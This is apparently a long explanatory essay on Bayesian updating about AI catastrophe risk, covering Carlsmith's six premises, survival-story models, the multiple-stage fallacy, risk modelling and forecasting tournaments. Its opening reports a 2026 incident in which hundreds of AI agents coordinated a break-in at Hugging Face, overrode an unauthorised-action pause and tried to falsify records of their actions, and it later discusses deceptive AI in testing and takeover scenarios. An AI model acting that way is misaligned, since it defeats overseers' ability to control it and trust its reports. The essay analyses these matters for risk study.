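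Ajeya Cotra, one of the investigators, reacted much more strongly. In *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, Cotra (2026) says the incident feels more than halfway from the cheating by AI models known six months earlier to a full AI takeover. She had been wrong about how many agents took part, how much they communicated and why they attacked. She also hadn't expected agents to risk failing their own tasks to help others, or to work on falsifying the records of what they had done.

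Conditionalization uses all of the new evidence, and these details may distinguish the two futures better than the bare fact of a break-in. If they are twice as probable in a future that ends in catastrophe as in one that doesn't, a 10% credence in catastrophe should rise to about 18%. However, "more than halfway" describes a distance and doesn't give the probability of going the rest of the way. Cotra relies on further judgements for that. She expects that within about six months agents will be able to run secretly inside an AI company, and she thinks it plausible that they could then draw in more capable models and weaken the company's security. A critic could accept everything she found in the transcripts and still reject that forecast.

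### When an incident prompts precautions

The calculation so far treats the break-in only as evidence, but the break-in also changed what people did. OpenAI paused some of its training and now requires monitoring whenever its most capable models use tools in training or testing. After a severe alert, staff should pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert is a false alarm.

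In a March 2026 interview with Shapira, *This Top Economist's P(Doom) Just Shot Up 10x!*, the economist Noah Smith defended the view that incidents of rogue AI lower p(doom). This could be true if, for example, incidents prompt society to take precautions. Suppose an observer starts with a 10% credence in catastrophe. After a break-in, she thinks the chance is 6% if society responds strongly and 16% if it doesn't. If she gives a strong response a 70% chance, her credence falls to 0.7 × 6% + 0.3 × 16%, or 9%. If she gives it a 30% chance, her credence rises to 13%. The incident lowers her credence only if she thinks a strong response is more than 60% likely.

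*The swarm has made me feel AI risk in my bones* describes a change of mind in the other direction. Its writer had expected politicians and the public to react to the danger eventually, and became more worried on seeing that most of society wasn't reacting. This is consistent with the idea that incidents can lower the risk, because the writer was updating on society's response as well as on the break-in. A strong response might also be a bad one. *Preparing for a warning shot* cautions that people are far from guaranteed to draw the right lessons from such incidents.

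### The expected posterior equals the prior

If a break-in would lower someone's credence in catastrophe, the absence of a break-in has to raise it, at least slightly. This follows from a rule often called conservation of expected evidence. Let E₁, ..., Eₙ be the possible results of an observation, exactly one of which will occur, and let H be any claim. Someone who plans to conditionalize will end up with credence P(H | Eᵢ) if the result is Eᵢ. Her expected credence is

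Σ P(Eᵢ) × P(H | Eᵢ) = Σ P(H and Eᵢ) = P(H).

The first step uses the definition of conditional probability, and the second adds up the mutually exclusive ways H can be true. In the release example, the company expects a flag with probability 12.1%, which would raise its credence in a flaw to 19.8%, and a clean result with probability 87.9%, which would lower it to 0.68%. The average of these two credences, weighted by the probability of each result, is 3%, the company's prior.

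Joe Carlsmith applied the rule to AI in *Predictable updating about AI risk*. He noticed that many people who weren't worried about AI became much more worried each time they tried an impressive new model. If they could have predicted this reaction, they should have been more worried already. A person who is sure that the next model will raise her estimate of the risk from 5% to 15% has no good reason to keep it at 5% until then.

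The rule applies to the average change in a person's credence, so she can still predict which way it will probably move. A reader of the essay gives the example of someone who expects a 1% chance of catastrophe each year until 2050 and none afterwards. With 24 years left, the total risk is 21.4%. She is 99% sure that it will fall to 20.6% after a safe year, and the remaining 1% chance of a jump to 100% balances this small decrease. Her credence could therefore fall every year until the catastrophe happened, without her making a mistake.

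By the same rule, good and bad behaviour in a test can't both raise the probability that an AI system is dangerous. Someone who says that misbehaviour shows danger, and that good behaviour does too because the system must be hiding its intentions, is wrong about at least one of them. For instance, suppose there is a 20% chance that the system is deceptive, and that a deceptive system misbehaves in 10% of tests and an honest one in 1%. Misbehaviour raises the credence in deception from 20% to 71%, and good behaviour lowers it to 18.5%. Good behaviour is therefore weak evidence of honesty, and can't be evidence of deception. She could still say that *perfect* behaviour is suspicious, provided she accepts that a few ordinary mistakes would be reassuring.

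Optimists can break the rule too, if they take years without incidents as proof that AI is safe and incidents as proof that society will learn to control it. They would then count either outcome as support for optimism.

### Reports that share a source

When two pieces of evidence are independent given each hypothesis, a person can multiply their likelihood ratios, but news reports often aren't independent in this way. For example, Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) relies on OpenAI's technical report for its account of how the agents broke out. Forlini's *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (2026) also describes OpenAI's findings, along with those of the outside investigators.

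Suppose a reader starts at 50% on some claim in OpenAI's report and thinks the company is four times as likely to make the claim if it is true. She should move to 80%. If she then reads two articles that repeat the claim and counts each as independent evidence, her odds become 4 × 4 × 4, or 64:1, and her credence rises to 98.5%. But the journalists would have repeated the claim whether or not it was true, so once she has read OpenAI's report, each article has a likelihood ratio of 1. METR's evidence is partly independent, because its investigators studied the transcripts themselves and did not see OpenAI's report before publication, although OpenAI supplied the transcripts.

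The 700 attackers were copies of a few models and influenced one another, so they aren't 700 independent observations either. OpenAI describes one agent that paused because it recognised an action as unauthorised, then went ahead after another agent posted "GO". If each attacker had a likelihood ratio of only 1.1 in favour of some claim about AI agents in general, multiplying the ratios would give about 10²⁹ to 1, but that calculation assumes independence.

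### How evidence gets selected

People tend to hear about a test only when it goes wrong. Suppose developers run 2,000 similar tests a year, and one in 1,000 fails if containment is good and one in 100 if it is poor. A failure in a randomly chosen test would have a likelihood ratio of 10 in favour of poor containment. But with 2,000 tests, at least one failure is 86% likely even if containment is good, and almost certain if it is poor, so news that "a test failed" has a ratio of only about 1.2. The observer in the Hugging Face example avoided this problem by defining reliability as a yearly risk across all tests. Other questions can't be answered without the number of tests. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR wants outside researchers to be able to find out how often similar incidents occurred during training.

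Choosing what investigators see can also hide bad news. OpenAI chose the dates the investigators could cover, which ended on 13 July. They saw no agent succeed in editing old records, but Cotra says they can't rule out that some did so later. Someone who had a 20% credence that agents ever managed this, and who thinks half of the successes would have come after 13 July, should lower her credence only to 11% when the investigators find none. OpenAI could also remove non-public information from the report, though METR says nothing important to its conclusions is missing except where it notes otherwise. A commenter on *Brief independent investigation* still objected to the terms and wanted the access and editorial independence that US transport accident investigators have.

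Smith's own estimate shows a different kind of selection. He told Shapira that he asked several AI models for their p(doom) and that their first answers were about 1.5%. He then "badgered" them with reasons for more concern until their answers reached 10%, close to the figure he now gives. Someone who gave them only reassuring reasons might have got answers below 1%. The answers would not go much above 10%, which may be slightly informative, but the rise from 1.5% mostly reflects what he chose to tell the models.

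### Evidence that shaped the hypothesis

A person can also count evidence twice by forgetting that she has already used it. Suppose she gives a 10% chance to the theory that AI agents tend to cooperate against their supervisors. The break-in, with a likelihood ratio of 4, raises her probability to 31%. If she later counts the break-in again when listing her reasons for the theory, she reaches 64%.

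The mistake is harder to spot when someone invents a theory to fit the evidence. Suppose a general theory with a 20% prior and a rival with the other 80% both predict one of ten kinds of AI incident, without indicating which. Kind seven happens. A supporter of the general theory then proposes a version that predicts kind seven with certainty, and points out that the evidence was ten times as probable on this version as on the rival. But before the event, the new version should have had a prior of only a tenth of the theory's 20%, or 2%. Multiplying odds of 2:80 by 10 gives 20:80, so the new version ends up at 20%, the same as the general theory's prior.

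During its investigation, OpenAI says, it used what it had learned about the incident to make its monitors better at detecting such behaviour. If the current version benefited from this work, its success on the July transcripts is weaker evidence that it would catch a different kind of incident.

Known facts can support a new theory, but Bayesian updating has trouble accounting for this, a difficulty called the problem of old evidence. In 1980 the philosopher Clark Glymour pointed out that Einstein's theory of gravity got much of its support from a slow drift in Mercury's orbit, which astronomers had measured decades before Einstein completed the theory. By then their credence in the drift, E, was practically 1. If P(E) = 1, then P(H | E) = P(H) for any theory H, so conditionalizing on E can't raise the credence in H.

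Some Bayesians reply that we should ask what credence a scientist would have had in the theory if she hadn't known about the drift. That is often impossible to say, since without the drift she might never have heard of the theory. Daniel Garber suggested in 1983 that scientists became more confident because they discovered that the theory implied the drift. This seems closer to what happened, but it means they changed their credences because they learned some mathematics, and an ideal Bayesian would have known all the mathematics from the start.

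### Hypotheses nobody has thought of

To calculate a likelihood ratio for "AI will cause a catastrophe", a person has to consider every way that could happen, including ways she hasn't thought of. In 2023 Smith listed ways humanity could die out quickly, including nuclear war, engineered diseases and extermination by robots. In *Updated thoughts on AI risk* he adds that people could starve if AI comes to write the software that runs farm machinery and that software stops working. He thinks he should have seen this earlier, because E. M. Forster published a story with a similar plot in 1909.

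A person can reserve some probability for a catch-all, "something I haven't thought of", but nobody can say how probable evidence is under an unknown hypothesis. Suppose she gives 50% to one explanation of an incident, 40% to another and 10% to the catch-all. New evidence then arrives that has a probability of 2% under the first explanation and 1% under the second. The first explanation rises to 71% if the evidence is impossible under the catch-all, and falls to 9% if the evidence is certain under it. Either way, the first explanation is now 2.5 times as probable as the second. She can therefore compare the explanations she has thought of, even though she can't say how probable either is overall.

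Conditionalization also doesn't cover what to do when someone thinks of a new possibility. Edi Karni and Marie-Louise Vierø proposed that she should give it some credence while keeping the ratios between her credences in the old possibilities fixed. Their proposal doesn't determine how much credence the new possibility gets, and it doesn't fit Smith's case well. In 2023 he had missed that language models would learn to write and run code by themselves. When he saw this, his main worry became that a terrorist could use such a model to design and release viruses, which was a version of something already on his list.

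### Arguments as evidence

Shapira presents Smith's change of mind as a tenfold increase. Smith had put the probability of extinction at 0.1% and of the collapse of civilisation at perhaps 1%, and he now gives about 10% for the two together. He says he had been thinking only about a superintelligence with its own goals, and had neglected people who misuse a powerful but obedient system. He had seen what AI agents could do, but much of the change seems to have come from thinking about cases he could have considered before.

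In standard Bayesian theory, an ideal reasoner already knows every logical truth, so she can't learn anything from a valid argument whose premises she accepts. Real people can learn from such arguments because they have what philosophers call logical uncertainty. For example, someone who hasn't calculated the billionth digit of pi can reasonably assign a 10% probability to its being 7, even though the probability rules require 0 or 1.

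Scott Garrabrant and colleagues proposed a standard for reasoning under such uncertainty in *Logical Induction* (2016). They imagine a market where the reasoner's credence in a mathematical statement is the price of a share that pays 1 if the statement is true. Every day a theorem-prover publishes more proofs, and traders try to profit from mispriced shares. The traders are computer programs that have to choose their trades quickly. The reasoner meets the standard if no trader can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited loss.

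This requirement is weaker than immunity to Dutch books. The reasoner may have inconsistent credences for a while and lose some money, but it has to correct any mistake that a fast program could exploit forever. Suppose a simple program prints an endless list of statements that are all true but take years to prove. A trader could keep buying them cheaply unless their prices rose towards 1, so the reasoner has to learn to trust the list before it sees the proofs. If no fast program can find a pattern in the digits of pi, the price of "this digit is 7" has to approach 0.1 for digits that nobody has calculated yet.

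Garrabrant and colleagues proved that an algorithm can meet this standard. It simulates more and more traders and sets each day's prices so that they can't gain much. Its credences obey the probability rules in the limit. But the algorithm is far too slow for practical use, and its long-run guarantees don't include a useful limit on how long it takes to reason well. It also works only on statements in a formal language, and nobody knows how to translate an argument about whether AI systems will seek power into such a language.

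In *On Frequentism and Bayesian Dogma*, two researchers agree that Bayesianism strictly applies only where computation is unlimited. One still considers it the best way to reason in that case, and thinks people, whose computation is limited, should look for ways to get its benefits with less computation. The other thinks that some reasonable beliefs can't be expressed as probabilities, even by a reasoner with unlimited computing power.

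A person can treat a persuasive argument as evidence by estimating how likely she would be to meet one this good if its conclusion were true, and how likely if it were false. Clever people have written about AI risk for many years, so she might estimate 80% if the conclusion is true and 50% if it is false. The ratio of 1.6 would raise a credence of 10% to about 15%. If she then checks the argument carefully and finds no mistake, the ratio should be higher, because an argument for a false conclusion is less likely to pass such a check.

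## Breaking a catastrophe claim into steps

Most arguments that AI will cause a catastrophe have several steps. Someone who doesn't know how to judge the conclusion may still have an opinion about each step, and she can multiply her credences in the steps to get a credence in the conclusion. The result depends heavily on how she divides up the claim and on whether she accounts for how the steps depend on each other.

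### The chain rule

Rearranging the definition of conditional probability gives P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B | A). Doing the same for a longer series of claims gives the chain rule:

P(A₁ and A₂ and ... and Aₙ) = P(A₁) × P(A₂ | A₁) × P(A₃ | A₁ and A₂) × ... × P(Aₙ | A₁ and ... and Aₙ₋₁).

Each factor is the probability of one step given that all the earlier steps have happened. In the release example, the 2.4% for "flawed and flagged" was the probability of a flaw multiplied by the probability of a flag given a flaw. Using the overall probability of a flag, 12.1%, as the second factor would give 0.36%, less than a sixth of the right answer, because the audit flags flawed systems far more often than it flags systems in general.

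### Carlsmith's six premises

Carlsmith (2021) used the chain rule in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* to estimate the chance that humans permanently lose power to AI systems by 2070. He considered systems that outperform the best humans at tasks such as research or military strategy, make and carry out plans, and understand what they could do with more power. He defined "existential catastrophe" as the destruction of humanity's long-term potential, which could happen without everyone dying.

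| Premise | Credence, given the earlier premises | Product so far |
|---|---|---|
| It becomes possible and affordable to build such systems | 65% | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| It is much harder to build systems that wouldn't seek power in unintended ways than ones that would but still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 20.8% |
| Some deployed systems seek power and cause over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 13.5% |
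| This grows until nearly all of humanity is permanently disempowered | 40% | 5.4% |
| The disempowerment is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

Carlsmith rounded the product to 5%. He said he would probably add a percentage point or two for catastrophes that don't fit every premise, such as one that begins when someone builds a dangerous system out of scientific curiosity, without any strong incentive.

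Carlsmith's 65% for the fourth premise, that AI does a trillion dollars' worth of damage, assumes that dangerous systems are tempting to deploy. The overall chance of reaching that point is only 13.5% in the table. Even under that assumption, he leaves a 35% chance that the damage is avoided, for example because people see smaller accidents first and respond in time. His estimate for the fifth premise assumes that those responses failed. Carlsmith thinks such a world would be in a dire state, but he still gives it a 60% chance of avoiding permanent disempowerment.

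In May 2022 Carlsmith raised his overall estimate to more than 10%, without giving new credences for the premises. Fairly small changes would have been enough, since raising the third and fifth premises from 40% to 56% doubles the product to about 10%. When he tried low and high values for all the premises, the product ranged from about 1% to about 40%. His central estimate moved between 1% and 10%, depending partly on his mood.

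Liam Robins, who has also estimated p(doom) by multiplying steps and adjusting the result, published a figure of 2.76% in 2025 and one of 17.42% in a later post. The decimal places in such estimates mean very little, because moderate changes to the steps or to the final adjustment can change the result a lot. Raising the probability of each of six steps from 55% to 75% raises their product from 2.8% to 17.8%, so a sixfold increase doesn't require a complete change of mind. Averaging that 17.8% with the superforecasters' 0.38% would cut it to about 9%.

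### Listing the ways to survive

In *AI Survival Stories*, Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne (2025) start from four ways humanity could avoid destruction. Scientific barriers could stop AI from becoming extremely powerful, or humanity could ban the research. If extremely powerful systems appear, their goals might not lead them to destroy humanity (alignment), or people might reliably detect and disable the ones that would (oversight). Humanity is destroyed only if all four fail, so the probability of destruction is the chance that the first fails, times the chance that the second fails given that the first has, and so on.

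The table gives the results for five imaginary people. Each percentage in the middle columns is the chance that a way of surviving succeeds if the earlier ones have failed.

| | Scientific barriers | Ban | Alignment | Oversight | Humanity destroyed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong optimist | 90% | 90% | 90% | 90% | 0.01% |
| Moderate optimist | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 6.25% |
| Believer in alignment | 10% | 20% | 50% | 40% | 21.6% |
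| Believer in a ban | 5% | 30% | 20% | 10% | 47.88% |
| Pessimist | 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% | 65.61% |

Two figures in the preprint's discussion need correcting. The preprint puts the risk of destruction between 24% and 81% for someone who gives each way of surviving a 5% to 25% chance, but the lower figure should be 0.75⁴, or about 32%. It also claims that the strong optimist thinks survival is 6,561 times as likely as the pessimist does, but that ratio applies to their estimates of destruction. The optimist puts survival at 99.99% and the pessimist puts it at 34%, so the optimist thinks it is about three times as likely.

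Cappelen and colleagues conclude that the risk is significant, "say at least 5%". They point out that someone who gives the first two ways of surviving an 80% chance between them still needs to be at least 75% confident in the other two to keep the risk at or below 5%. The arithmetic is right, but it doesn't show that such confidence is unreasonable. For that they rely on separate arguments, for instance that competing countries and companies would struggle to agree on a ban, and that small failures of oversight would accumulate. The second argument is stronger over the few thousand years they consider than over the years to 2070, the period Carlsmith asked about.

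They describe the obstacles to the four ways of surviving as structurally independent, but acknowledge that conflict between humans and AI systems would make both alignment and oversight harder. Such connections can make it much more likely that all four ways fail. Suppose there is an even chance that the world handles AI competently. In a competent world each way of surviving fails 20% of the time, and in an incompetent one each fails 80% of the time. Each then has a 50% chance of failing overall, and multiplying these figures gives a 6.25% chance that all four fail. The correct figure is 0.5 × 0.2⁴ + 0.5 × 0.8⁴, or about 21%. Each failure is evidence that the world is incompetent, so the chance of failure rises from 50% for the first way to 68%, 76% and 79% for the others, given that the earlier ones failed.

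### How the list affects the answer

Cappelen and colleagues say that their approach puts the burden of proof on sceptics, who have to explain how humanity would survive. This may change how people argue, but the calculation has the same form as Carlsmith's. Each of his premises corresponds to a way of surviving, because humanity avoids the catastrophe he describes if any one of them is false. In both cases, catastrophe requires every listed way of surviving to fail, so adding another can only lower the estimate or leave it unchanged. If the moderate optimist thought of a fifth way to survive and gave it a 50% chance too, her estimate of the risk would halve to about 3%.

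Listing separate routes to catastrophe tends to raise the estimate, because any one of them is enough. Someone who gives each of four independent routes a 10% chance should put the total at 1 − 0.9⁴, or about 34%. She could just as easily give each of four independent ways of surviving a 50% chance, since neither set of numbers looks extreme. Catastrophe would then require all four to fail, which has a probability of 0.5⁴, or 6.25%. If both lists are complete and concern the same event, the two estimates can't both be right. Making both lists is therefore a useful check, although the rules of probability don't determine which estimate she should change.

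### The multiple-stage fallacy

People can get a misleadingly low probability for an event by listing many stages that all have to happen, giving each a moderate probability, and multiplying the probabilities. The writer Eliezer Yudkowsky named this the "multiple-stage fallacy". His example was the statistician Nate Silver's August 2015 estimate of Donald Trump's chance of winning the Republican nomination. Silver divided Trump's path to the nomination into six stages, gave him about an even chance at each, and put his overall chance at about 2%, but Trump won.

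Things with a 2% chance sometimes happen, so the result alone doesn't prove that Silver reasoned badly. A better criticism is that a candidate who had survived three stages would have shown that the usual obstacles weren't stopping him, which should have raised his chances at the next ones. If his chances had risen from 50% at the first stage to 60%, 70%, 80%, 85% and 90%, his chance of passing all six would have been about 13%.

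Carlsmith discusses this worry and accepts that it could apply to his own estimate. People may fail to imagine how much they would change their minds if the earlier premises were true. They may also hesitate to give any premise a very high probability, so every extra premise lowers the product. The conclusion can also be true when some of the premises are false, which makes the product a lower bound.

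He replies that a short argument can mislead too, because it can hide how many things have to happen. A rocket launch needs thousands of parts to work, but engineers can still expect it to succeed because they give each part a probability very close to 1. A long chain of steps does no harm if each probability is conditional on the earlier steps and the person uses high probabilities where they are justified. For instance, if someone splits a step with a 40% chance into four equally likely parts, each part should get about 80%. If they give each part a cautious 60%, the chance of the whole step drops to 13% only because they described it in more detail.

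As a check, Carlsmith restated his argument with three premises, which he gave probabilities of 65%, 35% and 20%. Their product is 4.6%, close to the original 5.1%. The shorter version should give the higher figure, because everything that satisfies the six premises also satisfies the three, but the discrepancy is small compared with his range of 1% to 40%. Carlsmith admits that he had already spent a long time thinking in terms of the six premises, so the agreement between the versions only weakly supports either.

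### Uncertainty about the numbers

A person may be unsure what probability to give a step, or the whole claim. Suppose she has two theories about AI. If the first is true, the risk of catastrophe is 0.1%, and if the second is true, it is 50%. She gives the first theory a 90% chance and the second a 10% chance. The probability rules then determine her credence in a catastrophe:

0.9 × 0.1% + 0.1 × 50% = 5.09%.

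Other summaries of the same opinion give much smaller numbers. The median risk is 0.1%, because she thinks the low-risk theory is more likely than not. The geometric mean, which averages the logarithms of the risks, is 0.001^0.9 × 0.5^0.1, or about 0.2%.

In *Dissolving AI Risk* (2022), Bates put a range of survey answers for each of Carlsmith's premises through a simulation and arrived at a risk of 1.6%. This is a type of geometric mean. Critics object that the arithmetic mean is the one that matters for decisions, and they seem to be right if the aim is to find one person's credence. (How to combine the estimates of different people is a separate question.)

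The essay's title alludes to a 2018 paper by Anders Sandberg, Eric Drexler and Toby Ord about why humans have found no alien civilisations. They pointed out that the average number of civilisations in a galaxy could be large even if the galaxy had a good chance of being empty, because a few very crowded possibilities can raise the average. The average is misleading there because the question is whether the number is zero. For AI, the question is how likely a catastrophe is, and that probability is the average over the possible risks.

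Uncertainty about the steps doesn't by itself lower the product either. Suppose a catastrophe requires four steps, and each is equally likely to have a 20% or an 80% chance of happening. If these chances vary independently, the average product is 6.25%, the same as if she had used 50% for each step. The geometric mean of the possible products is 2.6%, but it is lower because it is a different kind of average. If the chances rise and fall together, as they did for the competent and incompetent worlds, the average product is 21%. A simulation that draws each input independently leaves out this effect. Carlsmith noticed the problem when he ran simulations of his own premises.

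The geometric mean is also very sensitive to differences that hardly matter. If the risk under the low-risk theory were one in a billion instead of 0.1%, the person's credence in a catastrophe would fall only from 5.09% to 5%. The geometric mean would fall from about 0.2% to less than one in a hundred million, even though she still thinks there is a 10% chance that the risk is 50%. It is also unclear whether any theory of AI is reliable enough to support a figure like one in a billion.

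For a single choice between releasing and delaying, the arithmetic mean is the right figure. If the release example had a 5.09% risk of 100 units of harm, the expected loss from release would be 5.09 units, slightly more than the 5 units lost by delaying. Someone who used the median or the geometric mean would release the system.

The median is useful for other purposes. If a research team will soon find out which theory is true, the median of 0.1% is the result the person should expect it to report. The spread between the theories matters to someone deciding whether to pay for that research, as it did with the coin of unknown bias. Bates's approach helps with that decision because a single average doesn't show how much the possible results differ. The geometric mean gives a rough idea of the typical order of magnitude, but none of these decisions requires it.

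### Bayesian networks

A chain becomes awkward when one cause affects several later events. A Bayesian network represents these connections in a diagram, with an arrow from each event to the events whose probabilities depend directly on it. The events with arrows pointing to X are called its parents. The probability of any combination of events is then

P(X₁, X₂, ..., Xₙ) = P(X₁ | parents of X₁) × P(X₂ | parents of X₂) × ... × P(Xₙ | parents of Xₙ).

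This is the chain rule without the conditions that make no difference.

Suppose there is a 50% chance that AI companies are in a race. If they are, a company has a 60% chance of skipping a safety test and a 60% chance of ignoring a warning from its staff. If they aren't, each chance is 10%. The Bayesian network has one arrow from the race to the skipped test and another to the ignored warning. Each mistake has a 35% chance overall, so multiplying the two chances as if the mistakes were independent would give a 12% chance of both. The network gives 0.5 × 0.6² + 0.5 × 0.1², or 18.5%. If an observer learns that the company skipped the test, her credence in a race should rise from 50% to 86%, and her credence that the company ignored a warning should rise from 35% to 53%.

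Bayesian networks also reduce the number of estimates people have to make. A complete table for ten yes-or-no events needs 1,023 separate probabilities. If each event depends directly on at most two others, 40 are enough.

Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025), in *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management*, recommend such networks for AI because they make a modeller's assumptions visible to others. They warn that the arrows are a strong assumption and hard to validate. In the example, a modeller who forgot about the race would draw no arrows and get the 12%. For risks that vary together for unknown reasons, Touzet and colleagues suggest a copula, a function that joins the risks' separate probability distributions using an assumption about how the risks vary together.

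### Risk models and the data they need

*A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, December 2025) describes a detailed procedure for estimating risks from AI, developed mainly for cyberattacks. For each type of attack, a modeller estimates how many groups attempt it, how often each group tries in a year, how likely an attempt is to succeed, and how much damage a success does. If 100 groups each make 10 attempts a year, 2% of attempts succeed and each success costs $500,000, the expected damage is $10 million a year. If AI raised all four inputs by 50%, the expected damage would rise about fivefold, to $51 million a year.

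The modeller first estimates the damage without AI, using past frequencies, case studies and incident reports, and then estimates how much AI adds. A companion paper, *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025), represents the first stage as a Bayesian network. Records of attacks in which criminals used AI would be ideal for the second stage, but they are too scarce, so Murray and colleagues rely on benchmarks, which are standard sets of tasks for testing AI models. They might tell an expert that a certain coding task is the hardest a model can reliably solve, and ask how likely a criminal group with access to that model is to develop a particular kind of malware.

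The experts give a best guess, a lowest and a highest plausible value, and their confidence that the truth lies between those limits. They discuss their answers and can then revise them. A Monte Carlo simulation repeatedly draws values from the resulting ranges and combines them to produce a range of possible damages. Poor ranges will produce a poor result, however many times the computer repeats the calculation.

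Murray and colleagues secretly falsified three of the twelve probabilities they sent to one cybersecurity expert, along with the reasons for them, to test whether their reviewers were paying attention. He objected to all three. This is encouraging, but the test involved only one person, and his ability to recognise altered estimates doesn't show that the other nine were accurate.

Murray and colleagues also discuss how finely to divide a scenario. Smaller steps are easier to match to a benchmark and show where a safeguard would help most. But an expert who estimates the overall chance that a government's hackers will get into a network can draw on everything she knows about how such attacks turn out, while an estimate built from a list of specific methods will leave some out. Experts may also imagine different methods when they estimate the small steps, in which case the combined figure describes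 no attack that could happen. Murray and colleagues therefore advise against splitting a step when there are data on how often it succeeds but not on the methods used.

The procedure is also meant to cover loss of control over AI, but much of the data would be missing. Ransomware gangs attacked hospitals before they had AI, so a modeller can estimate how much damage they would do without it. A takeover by AI systems has no comparable starting figure. Benchmarks can measure some of the abilities a takeover would need, but experts would still have to judge how likely a system with those abilities is to seek power and how likely people are to stop it. A network could keep these judgements consistent and show which of them affects the answer most, but a figure like Carlsmith's 40% would still be a guess rather than a measured frequency.

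## Testing and combining forecasts of AI outcomes

If a probability depends on someone's judgement, as Carlsmith's 40% does, it helps to know how good that person's judgement has been. Researchers can score forecasters on questions whose answers are now known. They can also combine several people's forecasts, in the hope that individual mistakes cancel out. Both methods work well for elections, but they provide only indirect evidence about an AI catastrophe.

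### Calibration and discrimination

Suppose Ana, Ben and Cleo each give probabilities to the same 100 events, and 20 of the events happen. Ana gives every event 20%. Ben gives 60% to 20 of the events, of which 12 happen, and 10% to the other 80, of which 8 happen. Cleo gives 90% to the 20 events that Ben gave 60%, and 1% to the rest. The Brier score here is the average squared difference between the probability and the outcome.

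| | Forecast for the 20 events | Forecast for the other 80 | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share that happened | 60% | 10% | |
| Ana | 20% | 20% | 0.16 |
| Ben | 60% | 10% | 0.12 |
| Cleo | 90% | 1% | 0.144 |

Ana has perfect calibration, since the events she calls 20% likely happen 20% of the time. But she has no discrimination, so she can't tell the likelier events from the others. Ben has both. Cleo discriminates as well as Ben but is overconfident, and she still scores better than Ana. A respectable score therefore doesn't mean that a forecaster's probabilities can be taken literally. One in ten of the events that Cleo called 1% likely happened, which would matter a great deal to someone relying on her to rule out a disaster.

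### Why a good record says little about 0.1%

As Narayanan and Kapoor argued, exaggerating small risks has almost no effect on a Brier score. Saying 1% when the chance is 0.1% worsens a forecaster's expected score by only 0.000081, whereas saying 60% when the chance is 50% worsens it by 0.01.

The logarithmic score, which depends on the logarithm of the probability a forecaster gave to what happened, is more sensitive to errors at low probabilities. Forecasting 1% when the true chance is 0.1% worsens the expected score about a third as much as forecasting 60% when the true chance is 50%. But no scoring rule can make up for a shortage of events. If each event has a 0.1% chance, a test needs about 3,000 independent questions to have a 95% chance of including at least one event that happens. With 38 questions, there is a 96% chance that none of the events would happen, and the chance would still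 be 68% if each event had a 1% chance.

Telling 20% from 0.12% would be much easier. If 38 independent events each had a 20% chance, the probability that none of them happened would be about 0.02%. But human extinction is a single event, so researchers have to score people on other questions and check whether skill at those is related to views on extinction.

### The 2022 tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute's Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament ran from June to October 2022 and brought together 89 superforecasters and 80 experts on subjects such as AI, pandemics and nuclear war. They made forecasts about the next few years and the rest of the century, and could earn bonuses for persuasive explanations and for accurately predicting one another's forecasts.

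The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* reports that the median expert put the chance of human extinction from any cause by 2100 at 6%, and the median superforecaster put it at 1%. For a catastrophe, the figures were 20% and 9%. In percentage points, the groups disagreed most about AI. People who gave high estimates for AI also tended to give high estimates for pandemics and nuclear war, so a general sense of how dangerous the world is may explain part of the disagreement.

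Few participants changed their minds, but the conditions for debate were poor, so this doesn't show that arguments can't change them. One participant, commenting on the announcement, recalled spending about 90 minutes on a single pandemic forecast and often waiting more than a week for a reply, by which time they had forgotten the details. Another doubted that written comments were adequate and had wanted to set up calls. According to a reader, 51% of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters.

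The experts weren't a random sample of their fields either. About 42% of them had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. Many people in that community consider AI a grave threat. The reader who counted the dropouts suspects that experts willing to spend months debating existential risks are unusually open to strange ideas, and that this raised their estimates.

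### How the short-range forecasts turned out

The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* covers the 38 of 172 questions whose answers were known at the time. Four concerned AI, and three of those were about scores on standard tests: MATH (competition mathematics), MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) and QuALITY (questions about long texts). The fourth was about when an AI system would perform at gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which happened in July 2025. The table gives the probability each group assigned to what happened.

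| | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Olympiad gold by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

Both the experts and the superforecasters underestimated AI progress, but the superforecasters did so by more. Multiplying the four ratios between the groups' probabilities gives a likelihood ratio of about 65 in favour of the experts. This greatly overstates the evidence, because the four results are closer to one observation than to four independent ones. All four happened largely because language models improved faster than people expected.

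The experts did worse than the superforecasters on green technology. The experts expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 a kilogram by 2024, and the superforecasters expected $4.50, but it cost $7.50. The experts also expected machines to remove 0.6 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year, and the superforecasters expected about half as much, but the actual amount was 0.01 million tonnes. A general habit of expecting technology to advance quickly would explain why the experts were closer on AI and further off on climate.

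Across all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate, and both did far better than a sample of the educated public. However, individual forecasters were no more accurate than two simple algorithms, one that predicted no change and one that extended the current trend, partly because many questions concerned unlikely events or things that change slowly. For the same reason, the algorithms are useless for forecasting extinction, since a rule that always predicts no change would be right every time until extinction occurred.

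The institute had hoped to use short-range accuracy to judge whose long-range forecasts to trust, but it found correlations close to zero between accuracy and beliefs about long-term risks. A reader of the 2022 results pointed out that the forecasters Scott Alexander had singled out for their accuracy, including Samotsvety, gave higher estimates of AI risk than the average superforecaster. The reader admitted that the sample was tiny and that social ties might explain the difference. More of the tournament's questions will have answers in 2030, including whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that AGI exists. The superforecasters gave this a 1% probability and the experts gave it 9%.

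### What moved people in 2023, and what didn't

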